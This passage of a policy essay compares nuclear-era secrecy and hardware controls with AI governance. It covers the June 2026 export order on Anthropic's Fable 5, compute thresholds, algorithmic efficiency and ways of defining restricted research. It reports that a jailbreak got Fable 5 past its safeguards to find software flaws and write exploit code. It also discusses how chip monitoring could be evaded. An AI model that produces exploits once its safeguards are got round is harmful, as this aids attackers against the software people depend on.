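The lesson that secrecy comes too late partly applies to machine learning: it is true of the transformer, DeepSeek's method of training reasoning models, and all model weights that people have downloaded. It applies more strongly to weights than it did to the nuclear papers of 1939, because readers of those papers still had years of work ahead of them.

The lesson is misleading for unpublished results. Keeping them secret still delays others, and the record of the past two years suggests that the delay usually lasts months. Six months may be enough to repair a country's software before attackers get a better tool. But a delay that short is little help to someone who wants to keep a capability from a rival permanently, and no help to someone who wants nobody to have it.

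How long secrecy delays a rival also depends on who the rival is. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication most helps people who can use a discovery but couldn't make it themselves. A leading laboratory would probably rediscover a withheld training method fairly soon, but a smaller company might not. A criminal who can't afford to train a large model gains little from the method but a great deal from the weights. Keeping weights secret therefore protects against many more people than keeping papers secret does.

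A general rule on publication would also change the behaviour of companies with the most valuable unpublished methods least, because they already withhold them. It would mostly burden universities and open-source developers, whose work depends on publishing and who seldom hold the secrets the rule is meant to protect.

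## Machine learning research is largely industrial

Companies hold most of the unpublished methods because they build nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025, using a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. Companies alone made 87 (91.6%), universities alone made one, and companies and universities jointly made five. The count has no category for governments, so they made at most the two models listed under "other".

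Epoch AI lists only models that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or mattered historically. The list also understates the contribution of universities, which publish many papers and train the people whom companies hire. But these limitations are far too small to explain the gap between companies and universities. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone released 42 of the 95 models. Between 2014 and 2025, Google produced 191 notable models, while the most prolific universities, Tsinghua and Stanford, produced 26 each.

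In the 1940s the US government paid for almost all serious work on the bomb, and many of the cryptographers who alarmed the NSA in the 1970s worked at universities. A government that wants to restrict machine learning today has to deal mainly with companies, which own their research and sell the results to the public.

### What state secrecy would add to commercial secrecy

A secrecy rule takes from open science only what scientists would otherwise have published. In nuclear physics in 1940, that was nearly everything. The discoverers of plutonium, for example, wrote up their results for a journal. Machine learning companies publish much less. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for only four. If a government had classified the code for those 80 models, outside researchers would not have lost access to anything.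 As recently as 2020, developers released training code about as often as they withheld it.

So the nuclear record is a misleading guide to how much state secrecy would harm open science at the frontier of machine learning. State secrecy would still do some further harm, because commercial secrecy is looser. Companies keep secrets only while it is profitable, and one that has moved on to a better method may let its staff describe the old one, whereas Restricted Data stays secret until an official declassifies it. Engineers also take general know-how from one company to the next, which is usually lawful now but could be a crime under a born-secret rule.

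Commercial secrecy also leaves a company free to sell products built on its secrets. If a government also stops those sales, much of the burden falls on customers, as happened in June 2026.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was on general sale and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got round Fable 5's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

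The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7 and several of Anthropic's own older models. The company had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check the claim.

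The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The order barred only foreign nationals, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

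The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which makes one company apply for an export licence immediately, without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and a customer who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. It could reply that customers can distil a model from its answers, but the rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though programmers can work backwards from it to something like its source code. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23.

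On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the whole order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised officials early access to future models, staff to help test them and a share of its compute. The government had therefore won substantial concessions in 18 days with an order whose legal basis was shaky.

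Much of the disruption was a side effect. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from partner countries, whose work the safeguards were supposed to protect. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so some of the disruption continued after the order ended.

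Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year would do much more damage. It could also interrupt scientific research. In 2025, 45 of the 95 notable models were available through an interface that passes queries to the developer's servers. A psychologist who is halfway through an experiment on such a model can't finish if the model becomes unavailable, and nobody else can repeat the experiment.

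### Licensing without a licence

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order creating a review of frontier models. According to the Federation of American Scientists, companies can voluntarily submit a model up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

On June 26 OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 model but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. In early August it reportedly finished the detailed framework for these reviews but declined to publish it.

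Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, calls this a de facto licensing system. Conner had already made the case more fully in the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). No single step amounts to a licence requirement. But two weeks after the government forced a competitor's model off the market, OpenAI held back its own and waited for permission to release it. Other companies can infer that the government might also force their models off the market if they refuse to comply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same view in June.

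The claim that OpenAI acted out of fear is an inference, and the company may simply have wanted officials' goodwill. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said the framework relies on companies seeking the government's "good graces". Another Lawfare analysis attributes the pressure to government purchasing, since officials can make cooperation a condition of doing business with the government. If so, companies would feel they had no choice even if the executive order's promise of no mandatory licensing were sincere.

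All these explanations depend on a few large companies having a lot to lose. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers could not stop a determined professor from publishing, but the agency's objection was enough to stop Xerox, which could lose its business with the NSA. Machine learning has many more employers in Xerox's position. The weakness of voluntary review in the 1980s is therefore poor evidence that informal pressure on AI companies would fail now.

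The pressure works only on companies that need something from Washington. Chinese developers made 30 of the notable models of 2025, including 11 from Alibaba. The framework also does not restrict open-weight models after their release. An arrangement like this can delay the strongest American models by a few weeks, but foreign competitors can use those weeks to catch up.

The framework's secrecy can also hurt small companies. Conner lists basic questions that remained open in October, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether companies can share their models with other governments. OpenAI can call the White House to ask, but a small company can't count on an answer and may delay or weaken a product that nobody would have objected to.

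### Do export controls fail on intangible goods?

Two weeks after the order, Sherman argued in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) that controls have historically worked far less well on intangible goods such as software and data than on physical ones. The spread of Zimmermann's PGP supports this.

A control can still work when the product is intangible. People abroad could not keep using Fable 5 once the control took effect, because they had never held a copy. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that such a model stays in one place while people everywhere use its capabilities. This made it easier to withdraw than a shipment of machine tools, which the government would have had to find and bring back.

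The government could not withdraw the model from foreigners alone. Tech Policy Press suggests that access to a hosted model may be even harder to regulate than software, and in June that was true of separating foreign users from the rest. That may change, because an AI company with a few months' notice could check its users' identities as banks do, although users would lose some privacy and many would be slow to sign up.

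*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article for Foreign Policy In Focus, gives a different reason to think the control was weak. It argues that the government's reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests support the point about availability. But Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards before the government lifted the order, so officials may have lifted it because they had got what they wanted. Competing suppliers would also undermine a control on physical goods, so their existence doesn't show that software is a special case.

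Sherman's generalisation applies to model weights that people have downloaded or stolen. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the compatible argument that controls on published weights work only at the right chokepoints. The generalisation is misleading for a model that stays on its owner's servers.

### What secrecy orders did to wartime inventors

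The June order was too brief to show how a restriction changes what companies choose to research. The best measured evidence of that effect comes from the Second World War. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied more than 11,000 orders that the US Patent Office issued to keep inventions secret. The orders covered about one in 25 patent applications, in fields such as radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography. The penalties were the same as those Davida faced in 1978, but inventors could offer their inventions to the government and hope for payment later.

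The office cancelled nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945, so how long an invention had stayed secret depended largely on when its inventor had applied. Secrecy added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent on applications from 1940 and 1941, and almost nothing on those from 1945. Gross used this variation to estimate the effects of secrecy. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. He excluded applications from the Manhattan Project because most stayed secret after the war.

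To measure follow-on invention, Gross counted how often later patents cited the secret ones. Examiners added most citations at that time, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related, whether or not the second inventor had read about the first. Gross compared secret patents with one another rather than with ordinary patents, because officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy. On average, the secret patents eventually drew more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports that, in an earlier version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. Gross concludes that long secrecy left a missing generation of follow-on inventions.

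He also compared each firm's patenting before and after the war. Firms were more likely to abandon the affected fields if the patent office had made a high share of their wartime applications secret. This difference lasted until at least 1960, long after most of the orders had ended, and came mainly from small firms and firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office.

Products described in secret patents also took longer to reach the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents turned up. Almost none of the terms from secret patents did in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no significant difference.

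The policy did achieve its purpose. New terms from the titles of secret patents seldom appeared in other patents or in books until the war ended. Whether the secrecy was worth the lost inventions depends on what the enemy would have done with the secret patents, which citations can't measure.

This evidence has other limits. Firms that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones, and they reacted less. Demand for some military technologies also fell in 1945, which could have driven firms out of those fields. But government contractors should have been affected most, and they were not the firms that left. The Du Pont result comes from a single company, and other firms may have sold substitutes for the missing products.

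Patents matter less to AI companies, which can profit from an unpatented training method by running it on their own servers. A rule that only stopped them from publishing the method would do them little of the harm Gross describes, but one that also banned using or selling it could do a great deal, especially to start-ups with one line of research and no government contract. Gross's evidence also suggests that the harm could continue for many years after the rule ended.

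### Firms worked on the bomb too

Industry also played a large part in nuclear technology and cryptography, so being largely industrial does not by itself set machine learning research apart. Du Pont built and ran the Hanford plutonium plant, and the encryption rules of the 1990s applied to Netscape and Microsoft.

Du Pont's wartime record suggests that the effect of secrecy on a firm depends on who owns the results and who buys them. At Hanford, Du Pont worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government owned the plant and took all the plutonium, so Du Pont lost no customers to secrecy. In its chemical business during the same war, Du Pont owned its inventions and sold them to other firms, but its catalogue omitted the secret ones. This explanation fits Gross's finding that firms without government contracts suffered most.

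In their ownership and customers, AI companies are much more like the software firms of the 1990s than like Du Pont at Hanford. They pay for their own research and sell to businesses and individuals around the world. The lesson from cryptography that controls reduce firms' foreign sales and weaken products at home therefore applies to them, and the nuclear record is a poor guide to these effects.

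The Manhattan Project also depended on foreign staff, so reliance on them is a less obvious difference. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first reactor in December 1942, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos. But the government vetted and admitted those people individually, while the June order shut out every foreigner at Anthropic at once. Rozenshtein warns that even a control limited to model weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government, and would make recruiting abroad very hard.

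The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had already dropped by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, most steeply in the last year of its data. The June order came later and can't have caused this, but it makes companies' existing foreign staff harder to replace. Those staff also have more choice than the physicists of 1942, who could hardly have left for a rival laboratory during a war. An engineer whom an American company has to shut out of a project can join a competitor abroad and bring much of the tacit knowledge that the restriction was meant to protect.

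## Compute is a different bottleneck from uranium

Engineers who move abroad can take their know-how with them, but not a building full of chips. Many people who want to restrict AI therefore propose controlling the hardware and leaving the research alone. Nuclear history partly supports this approach. Physicists have written openly about reactors since the Atoms for Peace declassification, yet only ten countries have ever acquired a bomb, partly because fissile material is so hard to get.

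Training a frontier model takes a large number of specialised chips, which few companies can make and inspectors can count. A government that decides who gets the chips could restrict training without reviewing researchers' manuscripts or treating some ideas as classified from the moment someone has them. If hardware controls worked this way, they would avoid most of the burdens that secrecy imposed on nuclear science.

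### The case for counting chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares the uranium and compute supply chains step by step. Mines and mills turn uranium ore into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories make chips, and developers use the chips to train models. Both processes are slow and expensive, which gives governments time and places to monitor them.

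The comparison between chips and uranium is inexact because a chip is a machine, like a centrifuge, and the material it processes is data. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can watch the centrifuges and weigh the uranium that goes in and comes out, but inspectors at a data centre can only count the chips.

Chips look easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, restricts goods with both civilian and military uses, and each of these has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The concentration in chipmaking is the best answer to Horowitz and Kahn, who denied that AI has any input its owners can keep from others. But Sastry and colleagues warn that American export controls give other countries a reason to build a supply chain without American parts, so the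 monopoly may not last.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asks whether inspectors could tell if a country was obeying an AI agreement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check these declarations. National intelligence agencies tell inspectors about secret sites. The strongest version of this system has no known major failure. An earlier version, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to making a bomb in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting.

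For AI, Baker considers only training that uses industrial numbers of specialised chips. Each chip would have a built-in means of verification, such as a tamper-evident log of its activity. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation would be substantial, because engineers would have to find a way for a chip to prove what it had done without exposing its owner's data, and governments would have to start a limited inspection system early and strengthen it later. The conclusion covers only very large training runs, so it is useful only as long as dangerous models require runs that large.

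### The same capability needs less compute every year

For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency has used fixed "significant quantities" to decide how much missing nuclear material should cause alarm. These are 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, each roughly enough for one bomb. Skilled designers can use less, but physics sets a minimum, and no new idea has cut the requirement a hundredfold.

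Compute has no comparable constant, because better methods reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year. A capability that needs C operations today will need

C / gᵗ

after t years. Take a capability that needs 10²⁴ operations today. If g is 6, it will need about 4.6 × 10²¹ in three years' time, or 216 times fewer. If g is 2, it will need 1.25 × 10²³, or eight times fewer.

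The treaty proposal described earlier would allow at most 16 H100 chips outside a monitored building. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, the 16 together take five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how quickly that time changes.

| Yearly gain (g) | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until the need falls a thousandfold |
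|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²³ | 7 months | 10 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 2 months | 6.3 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 8 days | 3.9 |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 11 hours | 2.5 |

The last column shows roughly how long a limit delays a country. If a country can hide only enough chips to supply a thousandth of the compute a training run needs, a ban on that run will hold the country back until the compute needed has fallen a thousandfold. That takes log 1,000 / log g years, where g is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year.

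Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. Combined with a g of 6, this divides the cost of a given capability by nearly eight each year, so a $10 million training run would cost about $21,000 three years later.

The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. To isolate the effect of compute, they looked at three families of Llama models, each of which Meta trained in different sizes with the same methods and data. They attributed the improvement in frontier models that compute didn't explain to better methods.

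Ho and colleagues' estimate is very uncertain. Results from the three families ranged from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year. The researchers also had too little data to test whether efficiency improves faster for large training runs than for small ones.

Other estimates fall on both sides. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* uses an older figure of about 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025, counting only the compute needed to match a capability already reached. A commenter on the LessWrong version of that post objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. That objection is a good reason not to treat 60 as the general pace of progress, but someone setting a hardware limit still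 needs to know how little compute a follower would need to match a developer that used it inefficiently.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the problem already exists. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement in capabilities came from better methods, not just more compute.

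The disclosure has consequences for regulation. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, but its recommendation is more credible because it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than it affects most competitors. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result sixfold each year (a g of 6), though, they would cancel out the tenfold cut in about 15 months.

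A government that only wants to examine the few most advanced models can leave its compute threshold alone as long as the leading companies keep using more compute. But if it wants to keep a particular capability out of reach, such as help with designing a virus, it has to divide the threshold by g every year.

Each reduction in the threshold extends the rule to more people it was never meant to cover. Only a well-funded organisation can perform 10²⁴ operations, but after three years at a g of 6, the rule would also have to cover a university group that ran 16 chips for eight days.

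The gas centrifuge made uranium enrichment roughly fifty times more efficient. If machine learning becomes six times more efficient each year (g = 6), it matches that gain in a little over two years. The centrifuge also did not change how much uranium a bomb needed, so inspectors could keep tracking uranium by weight.

### Most chip owners are not the target

Bomb-grade uranium has few uses outside weapons, naval reactors and some research reactors, so strict rules about it affect few people. AI chips run chatbots, weather forecasts and searches for new drugs. Limiting who can own them also limits research, even if everyone remains free to publish. A biologist who can't get enough chips to train a model of proteins can't do the project, just as if a censor had banned it.

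Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost governments and owners about as much as nuclear inspections do, or less. But this assumes that the rules cover only data centres, and that developers can't get round them with the ordinary chips in home computers. Both assumptions become weaker as developers need less compute. Once a few dozen ordinary chips are enough, inspectors will miss what they are looking for unless they visit offices and homes.

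A government could instead let companies keep all their chips and restrict what they do with them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job it runs, including the chips, hours and model involved, and publish how much of its compute goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%. Customers would lose much less than under a limit on chips.

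Limiting compute for capabilities research requires much closer surveillance. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. Somebody would also have to decide which jobs count as capabilities research, so the government would still be regulating research.

Sastry and colleagues think current techniques for monitoring what chips calculate are probably too intrusive for an international agreement, because they could expose military or commercial secrets. They also expect some customers to move to whichever cloud provider monitors them least. Export controls on encryption similarly sent some buyers to foreign suppliers. A country that inspects its data centres strictly could lose business to one that doesn't, and learn less about what people are training.

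### One training run can supply everyone

A kilogram of plutonium can go into only one bomb, so a country that wants a second bomb has to produce more. But copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and whoever receives a copy doesn't have to train the model. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights.

A limit on training hardware works only if model weights don't spread from the places where large training runs are still legal. A government that wants such a limit to last will be tempted to ban the release of open-weight models and vet the staff who handle closed ones. Those measures would harm researchers who study how models work, and small companies that adapt downloaded models because they can't afford to train their own. Neither group needs many chips, so a rule about hardware alone would not affect them.

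The other option, restricting the hardware that runs models, would have to cover ordinary computers, much as the encryption controls ended up covering ordinary software. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, and some capable open-weight models already run on a home computer's graphics chip.

### Chips are harder to detect

Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so border guards can look for them with detectors. Centrifuge plants also release distinctive particles that inspectors can find some distance away. Baker knows of no equivalent for AI. Chips aren't radioactive, and a smuggler can ship them among other electronics.

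Inspectors who find a data centre's chips also have to establish what the owner has been training on them, because most chips will be in lawful use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which any trained expert can check against an objective standard. Researchers can't yet examine a neural network and reach a conclusion about its dangers that all experts would accept.

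Governments would have to make up for this with serial numbers, purchase records, site visits and logs built into the chips. Honest owners would bear most of the burden, since smugglers would evade the paperwork. Arms inspectors have dealt with similar conflicts between checking and privacy. Under New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, hosts opened the front of a missile but covered the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. AI inspectors would need a way to check computations without seeing their confidential details, and Baker says engineers still have to develop one.

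Very large data centres are much easier to find because satellites can photograph them. But developers need smaller buildings as the required compute falls.

### Old chips lose value, but not for every purpose

Plutonium made in the 1950s can still be used in a bomb, but chips lose value within a few years because newer ones do more work for the same money. If performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, a new chip does nearly four times as much work per dollar as one from five years before. This loss of value helps a government trying to hold back a competitor, because a country can't stockpile enough chips to stay at the frontier for long. Its suppliers can hurt it at any time by refusing to sell it the next generation.

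Old chips become more useful, however, to someone who wants a capability that others already have. A five-year-old chip performs as many operations a second as it did when it was new, and training a model to the same capability now takes far fewer operations. If g is 6, a training run that took 7,776 of those chips five years ago would now take one.

Inspectors have to keep tracking chips after the big companies discard them. The buyers of used hardware are likely to include universities and small firms, which have the least money for compliance. These buyers would have to register equipment that the original owner considered worthless, just as the main threat was shifting to newer machines.

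### How the secrecy problem comes back

A government whose hardware limit is becoming less effective can lower the limit, which burdens more and more people who use chips, or try to stop better methods from spreading, which burdens researchers. If secrecy kept outsiders to a g of 2 while the leading companies had a g of 6, outsiders would need 27 times as much compute after three years as they would with the best methods. A government worried about hidden chips would find that very attractive.

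This makes it harder to justify leaving research unrestricted. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum post, says that a proposal called Plan A assumes developers can safely publish their methods because inspectors will be monitoring every group of chips large enough to use them. The author fears, based on Anthropic's disclosure, that unmonitored chips will be enough much sooner. A reply points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. Even so, publishing methods is safe under such a plan only while dangerous training runs remain too large for unmonitored chips.

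Companies already keep many of their methods secret, which makes outside scrutiny harder. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. A legal duty of secrecy would extend this problem to universities and to companies that now choose to publish.

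*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, and notes that they would catch up more slowly if leading companies kept their innovations secret. They would still catch up in the long run, as long as some progress is shared across the field.

Companies could also measure the models instead of counting operations. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first round of training. More efficient methods wouldn't weaken such a limit, because it applies to the result rather than the compute used. But pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns in later training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that any limit based on pretraining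 loss would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks. Inspectors also can't see a model's loss from outside the building, so this approach gives up hardware's main advantage, that people can count it.

### Finding better methods may itself take compute

So far we have treated g as a fixed number that a hardware limit doesn't affect. Defenders of hardware controls can reply that researchers need compute to discover better methods, and that some methods only help in large training runs. If so, limiting chips would also reduce g, and governments would have less need for secrecy.

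Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute each removal required. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Including estimates for those they couldn't test, the gain was still less than a hundredfold.

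Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. By extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold advantage at the scale of 2023 training runs. A better way of dividing compute between a bigger model and more data adds another 3.7-fold at that scale, and the smaller improvements add 2.6-fold. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the two that grow with the size of the training run account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

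This matters for hardware limits because people with few chips have gained much less from better methods than the 22,000-fold figure implies. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. Also, researchers who can run only small experiments may never notice that a new method works well at a large scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow progress in methods.

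The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two formulas to show what is at stake. Let A be the quality of the methods and T the compute used in training. The usual assumption is that

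capability = A × T

so better methods always help. In an extreme case of dependence on scale,

capability = min(A, T) × T

and better methods stop helping once A exceeds T. Suppose that a law holds T at 10 while researchers raise A from 10 to 1,000. Under the first formula, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Under the second, it stays at 100.

But the same paper offers another explanation for Gundlach's results. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept giving them more compute. Under a strict compute limit, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small runs. Past data can't show how many such methods exist, because few people had much reason to look for them.

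Forecasts depend on the same assumption. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute also drives progress in methods, so slower growth in compute also slows growth in capabilities. This excludes by assumption the case that most worries some advocates of a halt, in which AI systems keep improving their own methods without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers that case and guesses that dependence on scale would slow this improvement only slightly. Davidson says the numbers in the argument are invented for illustration and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

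Companies behave as if compute still matters. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending goes to serving customers, so the total doesn't show how much compute a researcher needs to discover a better method.

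How much the reply helps depends on who can still run large experiments. Under a worldwide ban on large training runs, nobody could run them, and g might fall a good deal. It would fall for medical and scientific models too, since they use many of the same methods. If the rules denied chips only to a rival country or to unlicensed firms, the leading companies would keep finding better methods, and rivals would learn about them from papers, former employees or the products.

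The lesson that a government can guard the hardware and leave research free therefore applies only in part to machine learning. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may determine when a capability spreads, and to whom, but not whether it spreads. Nuclear inspectors can enforce the same limits for decades because a bomb will always need kilograms of fissile material. A government that limits chips gains a few years, and has to use them to prepare for the capability's spread, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

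## Machine learning is hard to separate from statistics and software

As a hardware limit weakens, a government may also want to restrict research on better methods. It then has to define which research is restricted, so that scientists know what is legal and officials know what to look for.

American nuclear law restricted information by subject. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The Atomic Energy Commission could release data it judged safe to publish. The definition was broad enough to hinder the development of civilian nuclear power stations, but a physicist who studied magnets could be fairly sure it didn't cover their work.

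The encryption rules of the 1990s used a number instead, the length of a key, which a programmer could check in a minute.

Machine learning research has no agreed boundary. Its central procedure is finding the numbers that make a formula fit data, which statisticians have done since the early nineteenth century. Regulators could count the operations in a training run, but they couldn't measure an idea for a better method that way.

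### Four definitions and four hard cases

A rule could define restricted research by its purpose, its method, the compute it uses or the capability it produces. To see how these definitions differ, consider four projects:

- A statistician invents a faster optimiser for regression. Regression means fitting a formula to data, for example to predict blood pressure from age and weight, and the optimiser is the procedure that searches for the best numbers. The same optimiser might also train neural networks.
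- An engineer finds a way to make a chip multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, more quickly. Training a neural network consists largely of such multiplications, but weather forecasters and bridge designers need them too.
- Biologists train a model on the sequences of known proteins in order to design new enzymes. They use the same kind of network as a chatbot.
- A safety researcher works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. She discovers that part of a network does nothing useful, and that leaving it out makes training cheaper.

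| Would the rule restrict it? | By purpose | By method | By compute used | By capability gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser for regression | No | Yes, if it can also train neural networks | No | Unknown until someone tries it on a large model |
| Faster matrix multiplication | No, unless the chip is meant for AI | No | No | Yes, because the same chips can train more |
| Protein model | No | Yes | Only if the training run is large | No, unless its methods also help general models |
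| Interpretability result | No | Yes, once it changes training | No | Yes, but only in hindsight |

A purpose test exempts nearly all this work but is easy to evade because a company can describe almost any project as medical. It can also miss important discoveries. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, which looks like a specific and harmless application.

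American law uses a purpose test for dangerous germs. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) quotes a 2001 law that makes it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as genuine research. But investigators in such a case start from a vial that few people have any reason to own, whereas a machine learning case would start from a computer and a file of data, which millions of people have good reason to own.

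A method test would catch the statistician and the biologists, who pose no threat, and miss the engineer. A compute test is the easiest to check, but researchers usually try new ideas in small experiments first. A capability test comes closest to what advocates of restriction fear, but nobody knows the result of an experiment in advance, so a researcher whose experiment succeeds could break the rule unintentionally.

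### How one draft treaty draws the line

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, combines all four tests. It starts with compute:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
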